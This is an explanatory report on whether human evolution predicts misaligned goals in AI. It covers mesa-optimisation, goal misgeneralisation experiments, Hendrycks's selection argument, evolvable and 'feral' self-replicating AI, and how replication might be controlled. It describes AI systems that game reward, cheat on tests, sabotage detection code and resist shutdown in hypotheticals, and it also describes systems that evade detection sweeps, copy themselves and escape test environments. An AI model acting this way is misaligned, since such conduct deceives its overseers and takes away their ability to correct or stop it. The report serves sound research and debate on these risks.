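A network that scores well in training may still behave badly once its circumstances change. People who worry about this often point to human evolution, in which a long process of selection produced agents with wants of their own. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured humans whose traits helped them or their relatives leave more copies of their genes. Biologists call this measure inclusive genetic fitness.
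2. Humans did not come to want inclusive fitness. They came to want things that usually went with it, such as food, sex and status.
3. New inventions separated the two. Contraception allows sex without children, and sweets taste good without providing much nourishment.
4. Developers also train AI models on a score, without directly choosing what the models will pursue.
5. A trained model may therefore acquire proxy goals, which are things that went together with a high score in training, and pursue them in new circumstances where they no longer do.

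Most of the dispute is about whether training resembles natural selection closely enough for the comparison to hold and, if it does, how much we can infer from one species.

### From an illustration to a forecast

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses human evolution to explain a possible problem with neural networks. Some trained networks might search through possible plans and pick the one that best meets a goal stored inside them. The paper calls such a network a "mesa-optimiser" and the process that trains it the "base optimiser". In the evolutionary case, natural selection is the base optimiser and human brains are the mesa-optimisers it produced. Plants are not mesa-optimisers, because they follow responses that selection has fixed.

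Let θ stand for the network's parameters and π for its behaviour. The base optimiser looks for

θ* = arg max E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Training selects the parameters whose behaviour scores best on the developers' objective, O_base, even though the network chooses that behaviour using its own objective, O_mesa. Because training scores only the behaviour, two goals that lead to the same behaviour get the same score.

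Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary agent trained to find the door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so an agent that tries to reach a door and one that tries to reach something red both get perfect scores, however many mazes they see. They behave differently only in a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door.

Hubinger and colleagues also explain why training might favour a proxy. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, but a child who dislikes pain can avoid the injury without that calculation. A proxy can also be easier to specify. Early humans could not observe DNA, so to make them care about spreading it, the genome would have had to supply an innate model of it, whereas a liking for sweetness needs only a link to the tongue. The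 researchers' case does not rest on evolution, though. In a footnote, they call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of human evolution more weight in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI that he first published in 2022. He argues that even intense training on an exact, simple score does not produce a system that pursues that score, and that this is what happened in the only known case. He also expects abilities to carry over to new situations better than goals do. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it does not correct a goal that fits every training case and differs only elsewhere, since such a goal causes no errors in training.

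Nate Soares calls the moment when this difference would matter the "sharp left turn". In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicted that some AI system's abilities will at some point begin to work far outside the conditions of its training, but its good behaviour will not carry over. He imagines a company that trains an AI in many games to let its operators remove it, apparently with success. Once the system becomes much more capable, it starts to resist being switched off, because that would stop it achieving whatever it is pursuing. Soares again uses humans as the model. They reached the Moon although selection had never favoured rocket engineers, and when they learned about genetic fitness they did not start eating and having sex for its sake. He says that part of the post summarises his position instead of arguing for it.

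Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, notes that squirrels had to survive winter before any squirrel could understand what winter was. A mutation could strengthen an urge to hide nuts, but planning to store food in order to spread one's genes would have needed a far more sophisticated brain. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that gradient descent will likewise strengthen whatever mechanism most easily improves the score.

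They also claim that such goals are hard to predict. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) paraphrases the book's argument that it would have been very hard to foresee from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or sucralose, a sweetener with practically no calories. This claim is much stronger than the one in the 2019 footnote, and harder to support, because it concerns what will usually happen and not just what can.

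### Two kinds of learning in humans

Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, objects that the argument conflates two processes. Natural selection changed the human genome over many generations, and the genome built a brain that learns during a single lifetime, guided by signals such as pleasure and pain. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the parameters that produce the model's behaviour.

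Pope uses this to explain why human progress became so fast. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step of natural selection. Other animals lose what they have learned when they die, but humans pass some of it on through culture. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. AI developers have no comparable wasted learning to recover, because they put most of their computing into training one large model instead of training millions of small ones and deleting them.

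He also denies that humans are an example of a system that learned in one environment and then went wrong in another. A person who grows up surrounded by sweets learns their eating habits in that environment. Ancient and modern people are, in his terms, different training runs of the same kind of system, so comparing them does not show how a single trained system behaves when its surroundings change.

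Pope concludes that evolution provides no evidence about either sudden jumps or mismatched goals in AI. He compares evolution to EVO-Inc, an imaginary carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, so other carmakers have nothing to learn from its accidents. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that rivals would have reason to pay attention if EVO-Inc had also won most of the market with the best-performing cars.

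Pope accepts that AI progress could still accelerate sharply if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data. He expects such jumps to be smaller than the human one and easier to test in advance. Mowshowitz replies that Pope credits the human jump to these same mechanisms. A commenter on Pope's post suggests another route, a system that keeps improving its own parameters without new data from people. AlphaZero did this by playing board games against itself and passed human level in days.

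The objection weakens the forecast of a sudden jump more than the worry about goals, but it changes what the human example shows. If the brain's reward system is the counterpart of a training score, then the example shows a fault in the score, roughly like the one behind Karl Sims's falling towers. The brain rewards sweetness, and people eat too many sweets. Developers can look for this kind of fault before they start training.

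Whether a learner comes to pursue its score is a separate question. Pope thinks learning within a lifetime is better evidence on this than evolution, though he calls that a very low bar. Many people refuse addictive drugs that would stimulate their reward system more strongly than anything they have tried. So they are not simply pursuing the reward signal, although most of us would welcome the mismatch in this case.

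### How much a genome can specify

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador put numbers on the gap between genome and brain. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compared the information in a genome with the information needed to list every connection in a nervous system. To specify where one connection goes in a brain of 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. The same sum for the worm *C. elegans* gives a very different result:

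| | *C. elegans* | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | 10¹¹ |
| Connections | About 7,000 | 10¹⁴ |
| Bits to specify one connection | About 8 | About 37 |
| Bits to list them all | About 58,000 | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Genome capacity, at 2 bits per nucleotide | About 200 million bits | About 6 billion bits |

The worm's genome could hold its wiring diagram thousands of times over. The human genome is too small to hold ours by a factor of about 600,000, even if all of it described the brain. Zador therefore argues that it must contain rules for growing a brain rather than a wiring diagram. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, but a human genome 40 times as large would still be too small by a factor of about 15,000.

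Rules can still produce elaborate behaviour that an animal does not have to learn. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and Zador reports that pups reared by foster mothers of the other species dig like their biological parents. Selection can instil a specific habit through the bottleneck, but it would struggle to instil a goal that depends on a concept the animal cannot learn.

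Training is under less pressure of this kind. A model with 7 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, holds 112 billion bits, nearly 20 times as much as the human genome, and gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly. Hubinger and colleagues thought a bottleneck favours compact solutions, including general-purpose planners with simple goals, and noted that ordinary deep learning does not have one. Developers also train language models on a great deal of text about what people value before training them to be helpful, whereas our ancestors never encountered the idea of a gene.

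In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky anticipates the reply that gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck, and complains that people who make it give too little weight to the one observed case. A better answer is that the agent in the maze would have the same problem however directly training set its parameters, because nothing in the data distinguishes doors from red things. A system can also have a concept without adopting it as a goal. Biologists who use contraception, for example, understand genetic fitness but don't make it their goal. Given Zador's figures, one reason why humans ended up with proxies does not apply to gradient descent, but the training data is still ambiguous.

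### Counting humans as a success

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell (2023) disputes the premise that humans went wrong by evolution's measure, which he takes to be roughly the number of copies of human genes. He puts humans above 10,000 on a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1. He adds that if intelligent species usually lost interest in reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of other civilisations that died out for that reason, and we know of none. He admits that this evidence is biased, since people can look for ruins only if their own species survived.

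Commenters on the post replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not a larger total. Suppose carriers of a gene always leave 5% more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene lowers everyone's fertility as it spreads, by 10% once every member of the species has it. The gene keeps spreading until everyone has it, and a population that was initially stable then shrinks by 5.5% a generation (1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945). Cannell answers that selection among larger groups limits the spread of such genes, and that humans are not a failure on any reasonable measure. His critics think that selection within species is far stronger than selection between them.

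Even if success is measured by relative frequency, most people know they could leave more descendants than they do. A participant in the discussion of *The evolution argument sucks* concludes that humans have babies at a rate far better than chance but far worse than the optimum, and that whether this counts as "aligned" is a matter of interpretation.

Cannell is right to separate motives from results. A system can pursue the wrong thing and still do what its makers wanted for a very long time, as humans did while food and sex reliably led to children. But a developer can't use his figures to predict how long the link between a system's motives and the intended results will last. One commenter puts the world's fertility rate at 2.3 children per woman, close to the 2.1 that keeps a population stable, and many rich countries are already below 2.1.

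### Fitness and reward as records of what was reinforced

Another objection is that fitness was never a target that humans could have adopted or missed. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, whatever that trait is. In the nineteenth century, soot darkened parts of England, and dark peppered moths survived better there than light ones because birds found them harder to see. When the air became cleaner, light moths had the advantage again. The term "higher fitness" therefore applied first to dark colouring and later to light colouring.

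In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner made a similar point about reinforcement learning. The training program uses reward to adjust the model's parameters, which strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. The finished model need not represent reward, let alone have it as a goal.

On this view, humans seem to have stayed fairly close to what selection trained them to do. Selection strengthened hunger, sexual desire and attachment to children, and people still have all three. Contraception is also less of a break with past behaviour than it seems, because people limited family size long before modern methods existed, sometimes by neglecting or killing infants. A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about the evolution argument, adds that developers routinely train networks for very specific tasks and get what they trained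 for.

The criteria for success can change in training as well as in evolution, so the contrast is less sharp than the moth example makes it seem. In reinforcement learning against opponents, for instance, the best behaviour changes as the opponents improve. A system can also cause trouble by doing exactly what was reinforced. Selection strengthened the taste for sugar, which harms people who can easily get sweets. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that a model will seek reward for its own sake, but it doesn't ensure that behaviour strengthened by training will suit conditions the developers never tested.

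### What one species can and cannot show

If we accept the rough description of fitness as a measure, humans are an example of an optimising process producing an agent whose goals differ from the measure that shaped it. One example is enough to show that this can happen. Pope's objection limits how much we can infer about gradient descent from the human case, but it does not rule out the possibility.

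One species can't establish the other conclusion, that mismatches in AI systems are likely or severe. If we start by treating every rate of mismatch from 0% to 100% as equally probable, then after observing a single case we should be 95% confident only that the rate is between 16% and 99%. Even this assumes that human evolution and a training run are draws from the same pool, which Pope denies. Yudkowsky gives the example great weight because he knows of no other process that has produced general intelligence. That makes the example relevant, but it doesn't show that the example is representative.

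How far a model's behaviour would depart from what training favoured is just as uncertain. People who use contraception often have children later, and people who like sweets mostly eat other food too. Predicting from these examples that a trained model would resist its operators requires further premises about how capable it is, how far ahead it plans and what goals it has, which human birth rates don't provide.

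### Evidence from trained models

Training runs have a great advantage over human evolution as evidence, because researchers can repeat them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had kept its abilities in the new levels without keeping its apparent goal of reaching the coin. Placing the coin at random in even a small percentage of training levels made the agent much more likely to collect it.

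Langosco and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the imaginary red-door example. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it usually went for the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this preference in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. The agents had learned to detect the target through a single, arbitrary colour channel of the image. Changing only the random seed used in training could alter what an agent preferred. This gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that such goals are hard to predict. Nobody can rerun human evolution to see how much its results would vary.

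These agents were small and their goals were simple. More recent experiments test whether training a language model on one kind of behaviour changes others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the researchers classed about 20% of its answers as misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the training examples contained the same code but the user had asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

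This resembles a correlated trait more than a proxy goal. The training examples contained only flawed code, but training on them also changed the model's tendency to deceive or harm people, much as breeding guppies for large brains also changed how many offspring they had.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the same effect in reinforcement learning. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making the program exit early and signal that all tests had passed. They then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training process, choosing tasks they knew could be cheated in these ways. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to show more bad behaviour of other kinds in tests. When the researchers asked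 it to help with code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Ordinary safety training on chat-style requests made the model behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved in some longer tasks where it acted as an agent. As the evolution argument predicts, good behaviour was tied to the setting in which training rewarded it. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case worked better. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

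The reward for cheating was the same with or without those instructions, so no one could have predicted from the score alone what else the model would learn. This supports Turner's point about reward and Pope's advice to study training directly. The result also shows that a mismatch can be serious in a large language model, at least when researchers supply descriptions of the tricks and choose tasks that reward them. Because of those conditions, the 12% figure does not estimate how often models sabotage work in ordinary use. It also does not show whether the model had a stable goal of its own, because several goals, or a loose collection of habits, could produce the same sabotage.

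## Whether AI development is natural selection

After a model is trained, developers and customers decide what happens to it. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that these choices amount to natural selection, and that the AI systems it favours will tend to act against human interests. Philosophers and biologists have since disputed his argument, most recently in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2026.

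### Hendrycks's two premises

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

He starts from Lewontin's conditions. AI systems vary because armies, companies and individuals want different things from them. New systems resemble old ones when developers modify an existing model, train a new one on an old one's behaviour, or reuse its data and design. Some systems spread further than others because more people adopt or imitate them. Similarly, among web browsers, Chrome gained features and users while Internet Explorer lost them, and Microsoft built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome.

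Selection can meet these conditions without being dominant, so Hendrycks also argues from competition. He imagines a company whose AI has written good advertisements for a year from detailed instructions. The company finds it cheaper to just ask for another campaign, and later gives the system a bank account and the power to hire people. Rivals that keep checking every decision fall behind. He sees the same trend in AI research. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, IBM's chess program of the 1990s, but language models have abilities that their developers did not plan and do not fully understand. He accepts that worldwide coordination could stop the competition.

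The second premise depends on what "selfish" means. Hendrycks uses the word for behaviour that helps an organism or system spread its own information, often at others' expense, whether or not it has selfish intentions. Male lions that kill their rivals' cubs are selfish in this sense, and an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person without a job often is too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, describes selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans.

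Hendrycks expects competition to favour several such traits. An AI that a company depends on for its daily work is more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. An AI that only appears useful may spread as well as one that is useful. Animals evolve to help relatives, or others who may help them in return, but he doubts that either mechanism would protect people from AI systems far more capable than humans.

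The broad definition makes the second premise easy to accept but limits what follows from it. The design of the washing machine spread widely and put laundry workers out of a job, so it was also selfish by this definition. Concluding that AI systems will deceive people or resist being switched off requires showing that these traits help the systems spread.

### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen wanted to see the argument in mathematical form. *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, proposes two ingredients for a model. First, people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and most people do not want ruthless assistants. Second, people can reward AIs for good work, as employers do with staff, and stop investing in any that shirk.

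A very small model shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that AI systems with weak constraints perform better and leave 1.1 successors for every one that a cautious system leaves. In each generation, customers or regulators catch a fraction d of them and withdraw them. Relative to the cautious systems, their numbers then change by a factor of

1.1 × (1 − d)

per generation. They spread if d is below about 9% and decline if it is above. At 5% they gain 4.5% per generation, and at 15% they lose 6.5%. Competition is equally fierce in both cases. What matters is whether people detect the unwanted behaviour often enough to cancel its advantage, and neither Hendrycks nor Cowen estimates how often that would be.

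### Darwinian spaces

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He shows that AI development fits a broad definition, which includes breeding, and then draws conclusions that hold only when selection is blind. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between breeding and blind selection, as biologists often can, but Boudry and Friederich argue that the traits one should expect depend on it.

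Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. It places each population in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how faithfully its members are copied, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own features. Ordinary animals and plants are close to the paradigm case. Most computer viruses are marginal, because they spread at different rates but have no source of variation. Boudry and Friederich add a dimension that the philosopher Daniel Dennett used for human culture, which is how far intelligent agents direct the process.

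Present AI development is some way from the paradigm:

| | Wolves | Commercial AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and recombination | Mostly deliberate changes by developers, plus the accidents of training |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | From small updates to complete redesigns |
| Inheritance | From two parents | From earlier models, rivals' ideas and shared data |
| Reasons for success | Largely the wolf's own traits, with some luck | The model's traits, but also its price and its owner's market power |
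| What decides which are copied | Survival and mating | Developers, customers and regulators |

Boudry and Friederich think natural selection has less influence when innovations pass freely between lineages, as when one company borrows another's methods. Bacteria are a counterexample, since they evolve quickly by passing resistance genes to one another. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how an AI system might similarly find useful code and add it to its own. So AI systems differ from wolves in how freely innovations pass between lineages, but this doesn't show that they would evolve more slowly.

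Boudry and Friederich base their argument on the last row of the table, which matters most for autonomy. Intelligent designers can direct variation, selection or both, but directing selection has the larger effect. Even if every change to a model were random, people could still keep the changes they liked.

### How far AI is domesticated

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are a borderline case because most choose their own mates. By this test, Boudry and Friederich consider current AI systems thoroughly domesticated. People decided to build and release GPT-5. GPT-4 did not produce it by competing with other models and making varied copies of itself.

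The results of domestication depend on the breeder. People have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, and dogs that attack people are often killed or prevented from breeding. People have also bred dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich point out that an army could breed AI systems to kill in the same way, so "domesticated" does not mean safe. Such a weapon could be very dangerous without being selfish or having any control over its own reproduction.

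Hendrycks expects competition to weaken people's control over the AI systems they develop. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power, two other risky technologies, became safer in competitive industries. Passengers avoid unsafe airlines, regulators set standards, and accidents are expensive. Pan Am's legal settlements after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy.

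Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI differs from a reactor, whose main failure modes engineers know. A general-purpose AI system can fail in many ways that nobody has listed, and its developers can't read its workings as they would read a blueprint. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding inheritance, but they also mention new potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous, so people can control which plants reproduce and still get a trait nobody wanted.

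Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for cases where people favour certain animals or plants without intending to change the breed. Flattery by chatbots may be a modern example. Few customers would ask for an assistant that tells them what they want to hear, but if people rate flattering answers highly, training and sales will both favour it. Hendrycks warned of this in 2023, and Boudry himself has described current systems as sycophantic. Intelligent selectors can therefore end up with traits they would not choose on reflection, though flattery is far from a drive to dominate.

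Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision would "go feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. If the copies also varied, blind selection could produce systems that compete for resources and resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be a grave danger. They add that a highly intelligent system might plan its own successors, in which case selection would still not be blind. But that would do little to reassure people if the system chose successors by criteria they didn't share.

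### Evolvable AI

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in PNAS on what they call evolvable AI. They define it as AI "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution" (abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*). They think such AI may soon emerge from current trends.

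Such a system has to replicate and meet Lewontin's conditions, but it need not pass on a whole model. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, note that the PNAS paper treats fine-tuned versions, merged models, and adapters (small sets of extra parameters) as genetic material. Someone who downloads an open model, fine-tunes it and uploads the result has made a variant that others can copy. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that AI systems can pass on traits they acquire and can improve by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation.

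The three researchers consider the ability to evolve greater complexity a more important threshold than human-level intelligence. Evolvable AI might become dangerous long before it reached that level, just as a virus can cause a pandemic without any intelligence.

Like Boudry and Friederich, they separate two kinds of selection. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria and control reproduction, while in an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment that people don't control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts this distinction but disputes where current systems belong. Their paper presents the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry classes it as breeding because, as he correctly notes, people chose the programming tasks that determine which agents have offspring.

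Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that breeding AI is riskier than breeding animals. Farmers select for traits such as coat colour or the taste of milk, which hardly affect their ability to control the animal. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and people can control animals because people have more of that ability. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The example shows that greater skill need not bring a wish to escape, but it is weak evidence about systems that can also run software and spend money, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board.

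They also object that no single breeder is in charge. Hobbyists and competitors can copy and modify open models, and even if the original company selects for docility, a later platform may select for engagement or for evading filters. Boudry compares this to medieval farming, where thousands of people bred crops and dogs for their own purposes. He thinks these varied aims make all AI systems less likely to evolve in the same direction, and that any harm would come from the people who did the selecting.

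People who select AI agents for different purposes can still favour the same trait if it helps with almost all of those purposes. Dog breeders want different shapes, so their preferences about shape cancel out. But a trader, a game designer and a criminal might all prefer an agent that restarts itself after a failure and rarely asks for permission. Thousands of people selecting agents independently could therefore increase the agents' behavioural autonomy, though the agents would still have no reproductive autonomy.

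### Controlling replication

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the main safeguard the three propose is to keep the reproduction of AI systems under centralised human control. This control would have to be "absolute and complete", because partial control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

Suppose 10,000 ordinary copies of a program are running without permission, along with ten copies of a variant that is harder to find. Each sweep to delete them removes 99% of the ordinary copies and 50% of the variant. If no copies reproduce, two sweeps leave about one ordinary copy and two or three of the variant. The variant's share has risen from 0.1% to about 70%, but almost all the copies are gone. If the survivors triple after each sweep, however, the ordinary copies fall by 97% per round and the variant grows by 50%. Eradication then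 depends on deleting the hardest-to-find copies faster than they multiply.

Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because somebody releases them, and that they would be very hard to eliminate. He expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe, because computer viruses have competed with antivirus software for decades without disaster and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He also expects well-behaved AI systems to help hunt down the feral ones. A reader of his essay points out that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into their ancestors, so feral AI might keep some of its docility.

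The comparison with parasites is strongest while feral AI depends on computers that people build and power, because it would lose that support if it destroyed those people. Hendrycks doubts that this dependence would last. Boudry admits an exception to his rule about extinction, since human hunters wiped out several large animals in the late Pleistocene. He notes, though, that feral AI would face much more capable opponents.

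### The exchange of July 2026

PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's objections, together with an answer by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), *Reply to Boudry*. Boudry then responded in an online essay.

Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry most directly about how near the danger is. They cite tests in which AI models copied themselves without being explicitly told to. They state that this "is not yet a consequence of evolution", but think it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry does not discuss these tests. He maintains that AI systems have been totally domesticated for their entire existence, and that natural selection would need a very large number of generations to give them drives of their own.

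A commenter on Boudry's essay thinks events have already made it out of date, because OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is good evidence that agents can act outside the limits people set for them, but it would be evidence of evolution only if the agents had left varied copies and some of those had multiplied more than others over several generations.

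Another dispute concerned breeding based on visible traits. Müller and colleagues argue that people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, or "phenotype", so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry agrees that this is a risk but answers that breeders have nearly always worked this way. That precedent is less reassuring for AI, because a single model can perform a huge number of tasks. If a model fails badly once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the fault. But if customers give the model a million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day. Some AI systems may also behave differently under test, as Ofria's Avida programs did, which is a problem plant breeders hardly face.

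Boudry uses "deception" in its biological sense. A moth whose wing pattern fools birds leaves more offspring, so the deception helps spread the genes that produce it. He argues that this does not apply to a deployed language model, because its spread does not depend on whether it fools anyone, and that its apparent deception is an imitation of the people who wrote its training text. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives a system leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training, and that the system could use this leverage to gain further abilities, including replication.

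Boudry's point is a good reason not to assume that a deceptive answer serves a hidden wish to survive. But his claim about reproductive stakes is too strong for models as a group. In his earlier essay he wrote that deception lowers a model's fitness, because companies retrain models that deceive and select against deception in later releases. If so, deception that the companies fail to notice does not lower fitness in this way, and their choice of which model to build on can favour it.

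Finally, they disagree about what to do under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that, since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, policy should address the worst outcomes experts consider possible. Boudry objects that the principle tends to leave out the harm caution can do. For example, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine during the COVID pandemic for fear of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did.

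The declaration's wording partly supports each side. It allows action before the evidence is complete, but "cost-effective" requires some comparison with what the action gives up, so the declaration doesn't require governments to plan only for the worst case. The two sides are closer in practice than in their arguments, because Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Such a ban would sacrifice few of the benefits people want from AI.

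### When a system can become a lineage

A rule about evolvable AI needs a way to recognise it. Rana and Singh propose that regulators look at a model together with the tools and memory around it, and check for five properties. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how such an assessment might work:

| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|
| It creates new instances of itself | Partly: the parent writes the child's code, but a fixed program decides when |
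| Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in its successors | Yes: the child inherits code |
| It has a way to vary them | Yes: the parent edits the code |
| Something selects among the variants | Yes: scores on programming tasks |
| It can act on the outside world | Very little: it runs in isolation |

The system has most of an evolutionary loop, although people still control which agents reproduce. Counting a system's evolutionary properties is therefore not enough without also asking who controls its replication. Rana and Singh propose explicit limits on release, such as barring agents from obtaining cloud computing without human involvement or deploying themselves unsupervised. They also want developers to be able to revoke variants and to keep lineage records, so that an investigator could trace a harmful trait back through earlier prompts, adapters and merged models. Companies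 could apply these rules to systems they host, but enforcement would be much harder for an open model that anonymous users have already downloaded and altered.

### Lewontin's conditions at three levels

Whether AI development meets Lewontin's conditions depends on what one counts as an individual:

| Level | Variation | Heredity | Different rates of spread | What does the selecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
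| Behaviours in a training run | Yes | Loosely: later responses resemble rewarded ones | Yes | A training program with a score that people chose |
| Whole models | Yes | Yes, through reused parameters, data and designs | Yes | Developers and customers |
| Copies that reproduce unaided | Possible | Likely, since copies resemble their originals | Not shown in a lasting population | The environment, if such a population arose |

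Behaviours in training meet the three conditions only loosely, because they do not copy themselves, but whole models meet all three today. This supports Hendrycks's claim that selection shapes AI development. However, people still do the selecting, sometimes without noticing what they favour, so in this report's terms it is breeding rather than natural selection.

At the third level, neither side in the PNAS exchange claims that a population of AI systems is already evolving unaided. Such a population would have to copy itself, find computers for the copies to run on, keep them running, and multiply at least as fast as people removed them. If each copy leaves 0.8 successors on average, 1,000 copies dwindle to about 107 after ten generations, whereas at 1.2 successors they grow to about 6,200. Even then, perfect copies would spread without evolving, as most computer viruses do, because there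 would be no variation to select from.

*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* holds that computers cannot evolve into humans' successors unless they learn to replicate themselves completely without human intervention, and notes that a program can improve itself without replicating. The distinction between improvement and replication is useful, but natural selection does not require complete independence. Biological viruses evolve even though they depend on host cells to replicate, and AI copies could evolve while depending on computers that people built for other purposes.

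*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that language models will compete for survival. Heylighen argues that living things have values because they must constantly maintain themselves, and selection removed those that did this badly. Language models have no such drive, because they produce outputs for people and take their goals from prompts. This counts against expecting a selfish drive in the models companies sell now, but it does not rule out natural selection among copies, since viruses and Tierra's parasites multiply without a drive to survive.

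## What competition selects for in AI agents

Buyers can often choose between an AI system that gives advice and one that acts on it. A navigation app suggests a route for its user to drive, while a self-driving car chooses the route and drives it. If systems that act usually win customers, then developers and customers will select for behavioural autonomy.

### The commercial case for systems that act

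In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building advanced AI to advise people instead of acting for them. Such a "tool AI" works out which action would best serve some purpose and displays the answer, while an agent also carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate choosing an action from carrying it out, so Karnofsky thought people could get most of the benefits of a very capable system without letting it act.

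The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replies that competition would make this restraint unstable, partly because human supervision slows decisions. If a supervisor accounts for half the time a trading program needs for each decision, improving the program can at most double its speed, and a rival without a supervisor will trade first. Supervisors can also make the results worse. In chess contests where people played with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, Gwern writes, players were increasingly losing through their own mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced mouse click.

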